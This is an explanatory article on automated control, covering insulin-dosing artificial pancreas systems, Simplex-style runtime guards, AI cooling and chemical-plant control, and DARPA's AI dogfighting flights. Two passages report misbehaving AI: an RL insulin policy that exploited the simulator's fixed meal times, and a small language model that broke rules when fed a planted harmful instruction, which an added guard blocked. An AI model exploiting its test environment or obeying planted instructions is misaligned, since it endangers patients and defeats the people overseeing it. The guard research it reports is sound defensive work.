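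Model predictive control suits automatic insulin dosing because its predictions can account for insulin already given. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a randomized trial that compared it with a simpler controller that reacts to the size, duration and direction of the error. Participants spent 74.4 per cent of the time in the target glucose range with model predictive control and 63.7 per cent with the simpler controller.

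### Three hundred virtual patients

Nobody could safely tune such a controller by trial and error on patients, so researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. A much simpler ancestor, the Minimal Model of 1979, shows how equations can represent the delay. With a term added for food, it is:

dG/dt = −(p₁ + X) × G + p₁ × G_b + D

dX/dt = −p₂ × X + p₃ × (I − I_b)

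G_b is the level at which glucose settles between meals, D is the glucose arriving from food, I is the insulin in the blood and I_b is its usual level. Extra insulin lowers glucose only through X, which builds up and fades gradually. If p₂ is 0.02 per minute, X takes about 35 minutes to get halfway to a new level. The ratio p₃/p₂ is insulin sensitivity, which varies between people, so two patients with the same glucose reading can need different doses.

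The UVA/Padova simulator uses a more detailed model of how meals and insulin affect glucose. It has 300 virtual patients (100 children, 100 adolescents and 100 adults), whose weights, daily insulin doses and responses to carbohydrate vary roughly as much as those of real people. The controller receives readings from a simulated sensor that adds errors, and sends commands to a simulated pump with its own limits. Simulating one patient for a day takes less than two seconds, so an engineer can test a controller on all 300 in under 10 minutes.

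In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing closed-loop control strategies, so developers could go straight from simulation to studies in people. The decision did not approve any controller for sale or replace human trials. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls the simulator "approved" by the FDA, which can make the decision sound broader than it was. Human trials of a control system designed entirely in simulation began in Virginia, Montpellier and Padova in April 2008.

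Kovatchev, who leads diabetes technology research at Virginia, warns that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in patients. He recommends using it to test extreme situations, check that a controller is stable and rule out poor designs. Early versions kept each virtual patient's insulin sensitivity constant all day, although some people's bodies respond less to insulin around dawn. The 2017 version added variation over the day. But *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulator still represents exercise rigidly and has limited ability to handle fat and protein in meals. Fat and protein matter in foods such as pizza, which can keep glucose high for a long time.

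Simulated trials also tend to leave out how patients use a treatment. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists dosing errors and failure to follow the treatment among the missing factors. Both are common in diabetes. *Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025) reports that up to half of adolescents skip or delay their insulin for meals or snacks.

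### From alarms to automatic doses

Machines that controlled glucose automatically existed long before the simulator. The Biostator, from 1977, was the size of a refrigerator and had to be connected to the patient's veins, so it was unsuitable for home use. Wearable sensors arrived in 1999 and later gained alarms for current and predicted low glucose, but the patient still had to decide what to do.

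More sophisticated advice has not clearly helped. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomized trials of programs that adapted their mealtime dose recommendations to past results. Neither program significantly increased time in range compared with an ordinary dose calculator. In one trial, people accepted 79 per cent of the adaptive program's recommendations and 94 per cent of the ordinary calculator's.

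Manufacturers then let software stop the pump to prevent hypoglycaemia. This was a cautious first step, because stopping the pump by mistake leads to high glucose, which usually does harm more slowly than low glucose.

Letting software increase the dose was riskier. In two of the early hospital trials, staff copied every sensor reading into the controller by hand and entered the doses it calculated into the pump, so they could have caught an absurd one. In a 38-patient trial published in 2012, a laptop wired to the sensor and pump made both transfers automatically. By then, researchers in Padova and Montpellier had run two-day trials outside hospital with a phone-based system designed for remote monitoring.

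Unsupervised home use began at night, when people rarely eat or exercise. Thabit, Elleri and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, combined trials with 40 participants. In a later trial, reported in *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy*, 29 adults used a closed loop at home around the clock. Their glucose was in the target range 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with 65.6 per cent on their usual pump treatment.

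### Hybrid systems in trials and daily life

Most of these systems are hybrids, in which the user announces each meal and the software adjusts the insulin the rest of the time. The main randomized trial, by Brown and colleagues in 2019, tested one called Control-IQ in 168 people aged 14 or over for six months. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with Control-IQ, an increase of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59 per cent in the comparison group. Time with low glucose also fell relative to the comparison group, and every participant completed the trial.

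The comparison group also had a pump and a continuous sensor, so the difference comes mostly from the automation. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combined seven trials and found a similar gain of 11.75 percentage points, but found no significant reduction in low glucose during the day, when meals and exercise make control harder.

Royston and colleagues describe hybrid systems as the standard of care for type 1 diabetes. The six approved systems they list in clinical use all adjust insulin every 5 to 10 minutes. Every five minutes, one of them, Omnipod 5, predicts glucose an hour ahead and delivers small doses to keep it near the target. Control-IQ has a lot of autonomy in Eslami and Yu's sense, but no agency, because it doesn't learn from its user.

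Results in daily use are close to those in trials. Control-IQ users had a median time in range of 74 per cent over a year, up from 64 per cent before they started using it. More than 100,000 users of another system, the Medtronic 780G, averaged 72 per cent. These figures can't show which system is better, because the users and their circumstances differed. Access remains limited. In the UK, fewer than 20 per cent of people with type 1 diabetes use any insulin pump.

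Hybrid systems also help people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin and don't produce enough of it. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Kitsios and Trakatelli, 2026) describes a trial with 319 participants. Time in range rose from 48 to 64 per cent with a hybrid system and from 51 to 52 per cent with the usual treatment. The only episode of severe hypoglycaemia occurred in a person using the hybrid system.

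### Loops without meal announcements

A fully closed loop has to respond to meals without the user reporting them. The table shows three small crossover trials, in which each participant tried both treatments.

| Participants | Time on closed loop | In range, closed loop | In range, usual treatment | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 adults with type 2 diabetes | 8 weeks | 66.3% | 32.3% | No significant difference |
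| 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis | 20 days | 52.8% | 37.7% | 0.1%, against 0.2% |
| 6 adults with type 1 diabetes | 7 days, some with meal input | 67.7% without meal input | No statistical comparison | 1.6% |

Reviews give different sizes for the eight-week trial because the number of participants fell at each stage. The original paper, *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023), reports that the team recruited 30 people and randomized 28, and that 26 went through both treatment periods. Kitsios and Trakatelli give the number as 28.

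The gain of 34 percentage points in that trial is not directly comparable with the much smaller gain with Control-IQ, because the two trials used different comparison treatments. Daly and colleagues hid the sensor's readings from participants during the usual treatment, so their trial measured the benefit of the whole system over standard insulin therapy. Brown's trial measured what automation added to a pump and a visible sensor.

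Type 1 diabetes is harder to control this way because the body makes almost no insulin to compensate for the controller's mistakes. The small trial in the table, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), also tested a simplified way of signalling meals, which raised time in range to 70.5 per cent. In another study, 16 adolescents using an open-source system without mealtime doses averaged 81 per cent time in range. That result is encouraging, but the group was small, and volunteers for such a study may manage their diabetes unusually well.

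Software can try to detect meals from glucose readings, but it does so late. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a neural network that detected 83.3 per cent of meals, after 25.9 minutes on average. About one in six of its detections was false. If the system gives a full mealtime dose after a false detection, the patient receives insulin with no food to balance it.

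### Copying a controller or learning by trial and error

The neural networks that have controlled insulin dosing in people mostly imitate older controllers. The Virginia group's Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas learned from about 4.5 million simulated days of decisions by an existing model predictive controller. The protocol for the network's trial, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), notes that researchers had already tested the older controller in three randomized trials. The network therefore had a clinically tested policy to copy, and engineers could check its doses against the original's.

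The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that 15 adults took part. Each spent 20 hours in a hotel with each controller. Rodrigues and colleagues report a time in range of 86.08 per cent with the network and 87.25 per cent with the original. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report 86.1 and 87.5. Rounding explains the difference between the two figures for the network but not between those for the original, so one review probably contains an error. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because the adjusted difference between the controllers was only 0.63 percentage points and the trial was too small to prove that they perform equally well.

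The network's main advantage was speed. It calculated a dose in 1.4 milliseconds instead of 8.3, which could help it run on the small processor inside a pump. The network in the six-person trial was also a compact copy of an earlier algorithm, and needed 11 kilobytes of storage instead of about 3,500.

Reinforcement learning searches for a new policy, and most of the fully closed-loop controllers it has produced so far have been tested only in simulation. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained a separate policy for each of 30 virtual patients. Without meal announcements, the median time in range was 87.45 per cent. This looks similar to the neural network's result in the hotel, but the study involved no real patients and tested each policy on the same virtual patient it was trained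 on.

Each policy needed more than 4,000 simulated days of training, or about 11 years. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the frequent failures during training would be intolerable in a real patient. They noticed that one policy's insulin delivery peaked about half an hour before breakfast, and suggest that it had learned the simulator's meal times, which varied by at most 30 minutes. With such a policy, a real person who slept late or skipped breakfast could have too much insulin and no food.

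Scores in the simulator also depend on meal size. Zhao and colleagues found that smaller meals often gave better results. They gave their virtual adults 290 to 400 grams of carbohydrate a day, whereas an earlier study that reported 89.56 per cent in range used 180 grams. Huang and colleagues, who combined reinforcement learning with model predictive control, report 72.51 per cent in virtual adults. Because the studies didn't use the same patients and meals, we can't use these scores to rank the methods, let alone predict how they would work in people.

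### What the patient still decides

Patients using a hybrid system still enter their meals, because the sensor can detect a meal only after they eat it. Most systems need a carbohydrate estimate, but users of the iLet, sold in the United States, choose one of three meal sizes. Some systems also let patients enter exercise or illness and adjust the glucose target. Patients have to treat low glucose themselves, because a pump that contains only insulin can't raise it.

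Dose limits reduce the harm when the controller or the sensor is wrong. Suppose a patient's preset rate is 1 unit an hour, and the software may deliver at most 3. If the sensor reads far too high for half an hour, the pump can deliver at most 1 unit more than it would have at the preset rate. In a patient whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, that extra insulin lowers glucose by at most 50 mg/dL. The same limit slows the response to a large meal that the patient forgot to enter, so a tighter limit isn't always safer.

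Zhao and colleagues' controller has a similar check outside the learned policy. It multiplies each dose by a factor that depends on the latest glucose reading and the one before:

factor = (latest / 112.5) × (latest / previous)²

The dose increases by 53 per cent if glucose rises from 140 to 150 mg/dL, and drops by 28 per cent if glucose falls from 95 to 90. Below 80 mg/dL, the check stops insulin completely. Huang and colleagues' version acts earlier by rejecting any dose that a learned model predicts will take glucose below 54 mg/dL. That prevents more lows if the predictions are good, but makes safety depend on the model.

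When glucose readings stop arriving, hybrid systems generally return to a preset rate of insulin, much like earlier pump treatment. This prevents the controller from dosing on old data, but the preset rate can't respond to a fall in glucose, and insulin delivered earlier keeps working. In the dialysis trial, the one episode of severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm wasn't running. Kitsios and Trakatelli report that people with type 2 diabetes generally keep their systems in automatic mode more than 90 per cent of the time, which can still leave them to manage without it for up to 2.4 hours a day.

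## Limits, checks and fallbacks around a live controller

The software in an artificial pancreas can't exceed a maximum dose, and the pump returns to a preset rate when readings stop. Engineers put similar safeguards around many other controllers, especially neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to prove safe. These safeguards are simpler components that keep the system within set limits whatever the controller does, provided they have working sensors and a good enough model of the system.

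### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s, has a main controller designed for good performance, a simpler fallback controller that keeps the system safe, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers can run an uncertified main controller because they certify the fallback and the decision module in advance.

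The decision module has to switch to the fallback early enough for it to work. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit, from recoverable ones, in which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. A car heading for a wall one metre away at 100 kilometres an hour is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything yet, but not a recoverable one, because it can't stop in time.

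Suppose the reservoir overflows above 100 million cubic metres, and the worst storm its engineers plan for brings 20 million a day for two days. The fallback releases 12 million a day, the most the river can carry. The volume would still rise by 8 million a day, or 16 million over the storm, so the fallback must take over before the volume passes 84 million.

The main controller stays in charge between checks, so the decision module needs a margin:

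switching threshold = recoverable limit − fastest possible rise × time between checks

If the main controller released only its minimum of 4 million a day during the storm, the volume would rise by 16 million a day. With one check a day, the threshold is 84 − 16 = 68 million. With one check an hour, it is about 83.3 million, so the main controller can use much more of the reservoir.

According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module can also return control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable. As with the dam's flood programme, control should return at a lower volume than the one that triggered the switch.

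For a system with many variables, engineers may be unable to calculate all the recoverable states or prove that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. Before the system carries out the main controller's next command, the fallback proposes a sequence of commands to follow it, and the system checks whether that sequence would keep it safe. If so, the system stores the sequence and carries out the main controller's command. If not, it carries out the sequence it stored at the previous step.

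In one case study, this method prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that checking during operation gives the main controller the most freedom, but that a small on-board computer may not finish the check in time.

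The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if an operating-system fault crashes the fallback or the decision module. That is a good reason to run them on a separate computer from the main controller.

### Correcting individual actions

A runtime guard can also correct one action and leave the main controller in charge. One way to calculate the correction uses a control barrier function, a number h that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. For a limit of 95 million cubic metres on the reservoir's volume V, h is 95 − V, the room left below the limit. The guard allows only actions that satisfy

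h(tomorrow) ≥ (1 − α) × h(today)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining room that the controller may use in a day. If h starts at zero or above, this condition prevents it from becoming negative. (For a system that changes continuously, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α can be any positive rate.) Inserting the reservoir's bookkeeping gives a minimum release:

release ≥ inflow − α × (95 − V)

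Suppose α is 0.5, the inflow is 10 million and the planner proposes releasing 4 million. At a volume of 80 million, the minimum release is 2.5 million, so the guard doesn't change the proposal. At 91 million, the minimum is 8 million, so the guard raises the release to 8 million and the volume ends the day at 93 million. A higher α lets the planner fill the reservoir faster, but the guard must then make larger corrections near the limit.

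Like the planner's strict limits, the inequality can be impossible to meet. If the reservoir holds the same 91 million and the inflow is 20 million, the inequality requires a release of 18 million, but the maximum is 12 million. Engineers have to choose h so that a permitted action always exists, which at this dam means leaving more room before a storm.

A guard can also reject actions whose effects are too uncertain. Engineers train several neural networks to predict the same quantity, and the guard accepts an action only if

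average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

Suppose cooling water must stay below 8 degrees, k is 1, and the networks predict an average of 7.5 degrees for each of two actions. If the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.2 degrees for one action and 0.8 for the other, the guard accepts the first and rejects the second. If it rejects every action, it can hand control to the fallback or to a person. But networks trained on the same records can make similar predictions that are all wrong, particularly about conditions missing from those records.

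The guarantee also depends on the guard's sensors. If the reservoir's gauge reads 4 million cubic metres too low, the guard will keep the reading at or below 95 million while the true volume rises to 99 million. An inflow forecast that is too low has a similar effect. Engineers can add a second gauge or lower the limit to allow for the largest likely error, but they need to know how large that error could be.

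### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's cooling system is a well-known example of a move from advice to control. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, July 2016) announced an advisory system built on neural networks. Some networks predicted energy efficiency, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour. The software used the temperature and pressure predictions to simulate each recommendation and check that it wouldn't break an operating limit. Operators then reviewed the recommendations and carried them out.

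The operators learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they found that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the result, which controls cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it goes through these steps:

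1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions that break a safety limit or have uncertain effects, and selects the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's local control system checks that action against its own limits and carries it out.

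Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions in which the AI has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against limits in the cloud and again at the data centre |
| Continuous monitoring | Checks that the AI keeps within the safety limits during operation |
| Automatic failover | Moves the system to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit |
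| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the cooling equipment |
| Rules and heuristics | Take over the cooling when AI control ends |
| Human override | Lets operators replace any AI action or leave AI control at any time |

The conventional rules are the fallback controller, much as in Simplex, although Gamble and Gao don't claim a mathematical proof of safety. Both the rules and the second set of limits are at the data centre, so the equipment can still have a controller if it loses its connection to the cloud. Human override adds protection only if an operator notices the problem in time.

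The system improved energy efficiency by 12 per cent when direct control began and by about 30 per cent nine months later. Google attributes the increase to the growing amount of training data. Google kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range later.

The 30 per cent reduction isn't directly comparable with the 40 per cent Google had reported for the advisory system, because the two figures measure different things. The 40 per cent is the reduction in total cooling energy during a test at one live data centre, where staff turned the recommendations on and off. It equals a 15 per cent reduction in overhead, meaning all the energy that doesn't go to the computers. The 30 per cent is the reduction in energy per unit of cooling, compared with past performance. If a data centre needed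 less cooling, its total cooling energy would fall even if the energy per unit of cooling stayed the same. Gamble and Gao don't say whether their baseline includes periods when operators were already following the recommendations.

Google produced both figures, and no independent check of either appears to have been published. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the system as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because it could instead be a form of predictive control.

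### Tests in two commercial buildings

A later test is much better documented. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe working with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to adapt the data-centre method for two sites. One was a university campus, and the other combined shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

At each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran on alternate days for three months. The team excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use site. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the test, so the savings over an ordinary building's controls might be larger. The team included employees of all three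 companies, so the test wasn't independent.

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. It could guarantee that its actions stayed within their limits, because checking whether a temperature setting lies within a permitted range requires no prediction. But Luo and colleagues say that it satisfies the measurement limits only if its prediction model is correct. Both controllers sometimes broke the measurement limits during the tests.

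At first, the prediction model's networks ignored the controller's actions and predicted from current conditions alone, because the older controller had seldom varied some of its actions. The predictions matched the records well but were of little use for comparing a safe action with an unsafe one. The engineers therefore wrote tests of known causes and effects, such as how energy use should change when one of two chillers stops. These tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

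Sensor readings also drifted over time and jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. As another safeguard, the building's management system checked each action and changed it if necessary.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column purifies butadiene. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, because conventional automatic controllers couldn't. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, used reinforcement learning in a simulator of the plant to train a policy for the valves.

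The companies gave the policy authority in stages. Engineers first tested it on past and live data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that for the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The policy then took over the valves within rule-based limits, while the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe operations) stayed active. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, says the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

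Yokogawa (2022) reports that the policy ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that operators basically only had to monitor it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that several operators phoned during the test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The operators could have returned to normal control at any time.

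ENEOS formally adopted the system after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control and handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 degrees. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the system had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

All of these figures come from the two companies, and apparently no one has independently confirmed them. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference. The steam comparison is with manual control, and the companies don't describe an alternating-day test like the one in the commercial buildings.

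The evidence that the policy can tolerate changes to the plant is also unclear. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model remained in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. It later wrote that a new version with higher stability started in April 2022, after a shutdown. These statements conflict if they refer to the same shutdown, but they may refer to different ones.

### Simulating an action before carrying it out

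A simulator can also test each action proposed by a language model before the plant carries it out. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to respond to equipment faults. When monitoring software reports a fault, a language model looks up how the plant works and proposes a response, such as opening a valve or reducing the flow into a reactor. The system simulates the response with the fault present, and ordinary software checks the result against the plant's limits. If the response fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again. If no response passes in time, a safety system takes over.

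The team tested the method on two simulated plants, with ten runs for each fault. A run counted as a success only if the language model found an acceptable response, so handing over to the fallback counted as a failure.

| Simulated plant | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit, five faults | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Chemical reactor, three faults | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

(The paper gives totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 for the mixing unit, which seem to include ten runs without a fault.)

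Retrying didn't always help. When a cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten runs, and none of the runs that needed a second attempt recovered. A complete run took about 30 to 55 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a slow process but too long for one that needs a response within milliseconds.

The simulator can only check responses to faults that engineers have modelled. The plants in the study were simulations too, so the results don't show how well the check works when the simulator differs from the real plant. Vyas and colleagues recommend allowing for this uncertainty before using the method on real equipment.

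In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested a guard for office-type work, with no physical plant. Their simulated agents plan medical evacuations and supply deliveries and must follow rules about who may receive patient records, which permissions the agents need and how soon they must act. The guard tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated situation and allows it only if the result, together with earlier actions, breaks no rule. The guard checks earlier actions because actions that are harmless separately can break a rule together.

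In 400 simulated evacuations, a scripted planner that didn't know the rules broke them 77 per cent of the time without the guard and never with it. Adding the guard reduced the share of patient records delivered from 100 to 85 per cent. The planner still delivered the record in a permitted way in 80.5 per cent of the evacuations in which the guard refused an action.

The team also tested a small language model, with 12 runs per condition. When given a planted harmful instruction, the model broke the rules in 6 runs without the guard and in none with it. This is too few runs for a precise estimate. The guard can check only the actions that pass through it, and the researchers had to fix some gaps in its coverage.

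The Digital Twin Consortium (2026), an industry group, promotes a scheme that sets the software's level of authority separately for each action. The software predicts the effects of a proposed action, checks its safety and estimates the level of confidence in the prediction. It then executes the action, recommends it to an operator or holds it back. The demonstration the consortium announced ran on the digital twin of a hydrocarbon processing plant, so it is not evidence of results in a real plant, although the consortium presents the work as a move to real-world application.

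### Do tight limits remove the benefit of autonomy?

A new controller can't outperform the old one if a guard allows only the actions the old one would have taken. Luo and colleagues came close to this problem. Their limits sometimes conflicted and left no permitted action. At other times, the rule-based controller took actions that the learned controller would also have chosen but wasn't allowed to take. The team worked with Trane to relax the limits. Building managers found it hard to write down in advance every rule they applied by judgment.

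Still, the cooling systems saved energy within their limits, because conventional controllers waste energy even in safe conditions. Both Google's system and the one for commercial buildings learned to produce colder water than usual in some conditions, which reduced the energy needed elsewhere. On the companies' figures, the improvement was about 30 per cent in a deliberately narrow range, which is strong evidence that autonomy can be useful within tight limits.

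The objection is stronger when the goal pushes the system towards a limit. The water company wants the reservoir as full as possible, so lowering the switching threshold from 83.3 to 68 million cubic metres could reduce the stored water by 15.3 million cubic metres. Hourly checks would recover that water without weakening the guarantee. Several layers of fallback can also reduce unnecessary caution. At the dam, using an emergency spillway as a second fallback would let the main controller keep the reservoir fuller.

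How much a guard hurts performance also depends on how one measures success. In Kekatos and colleagues' evacuations, the guard reduced deliveries by 15 percentage points but raised the share of evacuations that delivered the record without breaking a rule from 23 to 85 per cent. In the remaining cases, the agent could not have delivered the record without breaking the rules, because no permitted destination was within reach.

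## Air combat software and military planning tools

The US Air Force let software that had learned to dogfight in a simulator fly a real fighter aircraft. Safeguards limited the harm it could do while engineers learned how it behaved, as they do for new controllers in cooling systems and chemical plants. Another American project, Thunderforge, uses language-model agents to draft and criticise war plans. These agents control nothing, and staff officers decide what to do with their work.

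### Training for the AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019 to develop software that pilots could trust. It chose the dogfight, combat between aircraft within sight of each other, as its test problem. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Lockheed Martin team trained the agent that came second.

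The simulator reproduced the F-16's flight in detail but simplified the weapons. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

At 1,000 feet this gives 0.8, four times the rate at 2,500 feet. A fight ended after five minutes, or sooner if one aircraft had taken too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet.

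The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health. A real pilot has to estimate these by eye and with imperfect instruments, and can lose sight of the opponent. The agent could adjust the throttle and the aircraft's control surfaces 50 times a second.

An untrained agent rarely hits its opponent, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The Lockheed team therefore added smaller rewards for getting behind the opponent and closing in, and penalties for flying too low. They trained three policies with different mixtures of these rewards. One manoeuvred for a position behind the opponent, one took damaging shots at close range despite the risk, and one shot more cautiously. A fourth network chose among them ten times a second. The team started with opponents that followed simple scripts and added harder ones as the agent improved, including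 earlier versions of the agent.

The results also depended on the graphics processor. Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by about a millionth from one processor to another. Over many decisions these differences grew, sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two. The simulated aircraft and its opponent were the same on both processors, so even a perfect model of the F-16 would not have prevented the problem.

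Lockheed's agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by five fights to none. The agent that won the trials also defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). These results are strong, but only for the simulated contest. For example, the Lockheed agent's two shooting policies learned to attack from every direction, including head-on, which would risk a collision in a real aircraft.

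### From the simulator to the X-62A

In December 2022, four DARPA contractors loaded their agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software could fly it. DARPA had planned to use smaller aircraft first, and says that skipping them saved a year or more. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit, and the weapons and opponents were simulated. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 flights that month, some of them with its own agents, which fought a simulated opponent at longer range.

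Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results", as he had expected. DARPA didn't specify the differences in its announcement, so outsiders can't calculate a performance gap as they can for the tokamak controllers.

The aircraft's safety-trip system, which disconnects experimental software when the aircraft leaves set limits, helped the engineers respond quickly to what they found. The decision module in a Simplex design works in much the same way. An official told AFRL that the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. This was probably possible because the safety trips didn't depend on the agent.

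The programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that work. That September, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The crews started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finally flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have met in 1.1 seconds if neither had turned. The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

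That is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if every flight had used the same software and none had needed an intervention, the true failure rate could be as high as 13 per cent per flight, at the 95 per cent confidence level used for driverless cars. In fact the software changed by nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average, so the later versions have flown far fewer times.

Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials would not say how often the AI won, citing national security. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said the previous December that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's tests of crewed against uncrewed combat. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes his remark, but it is unclear whether he meant the live flights.

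James Valpiani, the commandant of the test pilot school, told reporters in 2024 that there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Unlike the fixed table in ACAS X, ACE's agents were neural networks that changed from one flight to the next. Since formal methods for verifying such agents didn't yet exist, the team developed its own tests of whether they stayed within flight limits, avoided collisions and followed the rules of combat training. Those tests were enough for an experimental aircraft with a safety pilot, but they don't show how to certify a fleet of uncrewed aircraft.

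### What the flights left out

Flying a real F-16 removed the simulator's errors in modeling air and engines, but most of the gap between simulated and real perception remained. Search (2025), an experimental test pilot, writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the X-62A's agent received its opponent's data directly, in what may be fewer than 100 numbers, instead of finding the opponent with sensors. In combat, the agent would need sensors because an enemy would not share this data.

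An operational aircraft's sensors could produce megabits of data every second, and software would have to use this data to locate the enemy. Radar can give ambiguous distances and speeds, warning receivers can report threats that don't exist, and infrared cameras can lose an aircraft against the sky. Without satellite navigation, an aircraft's estimate of its own position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. Search adds that the X-62A had not faced an uncooperative adversary or flown any mission other than air-to-air combat.

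Two later programmes address some of this. VENOM uses operationally configured F-16s as test aircraft and aims to give agents data from real sensors. DARPA's AI Reinforcements project studies combat between several aircraft when each agent has incomplete and uncertain information.

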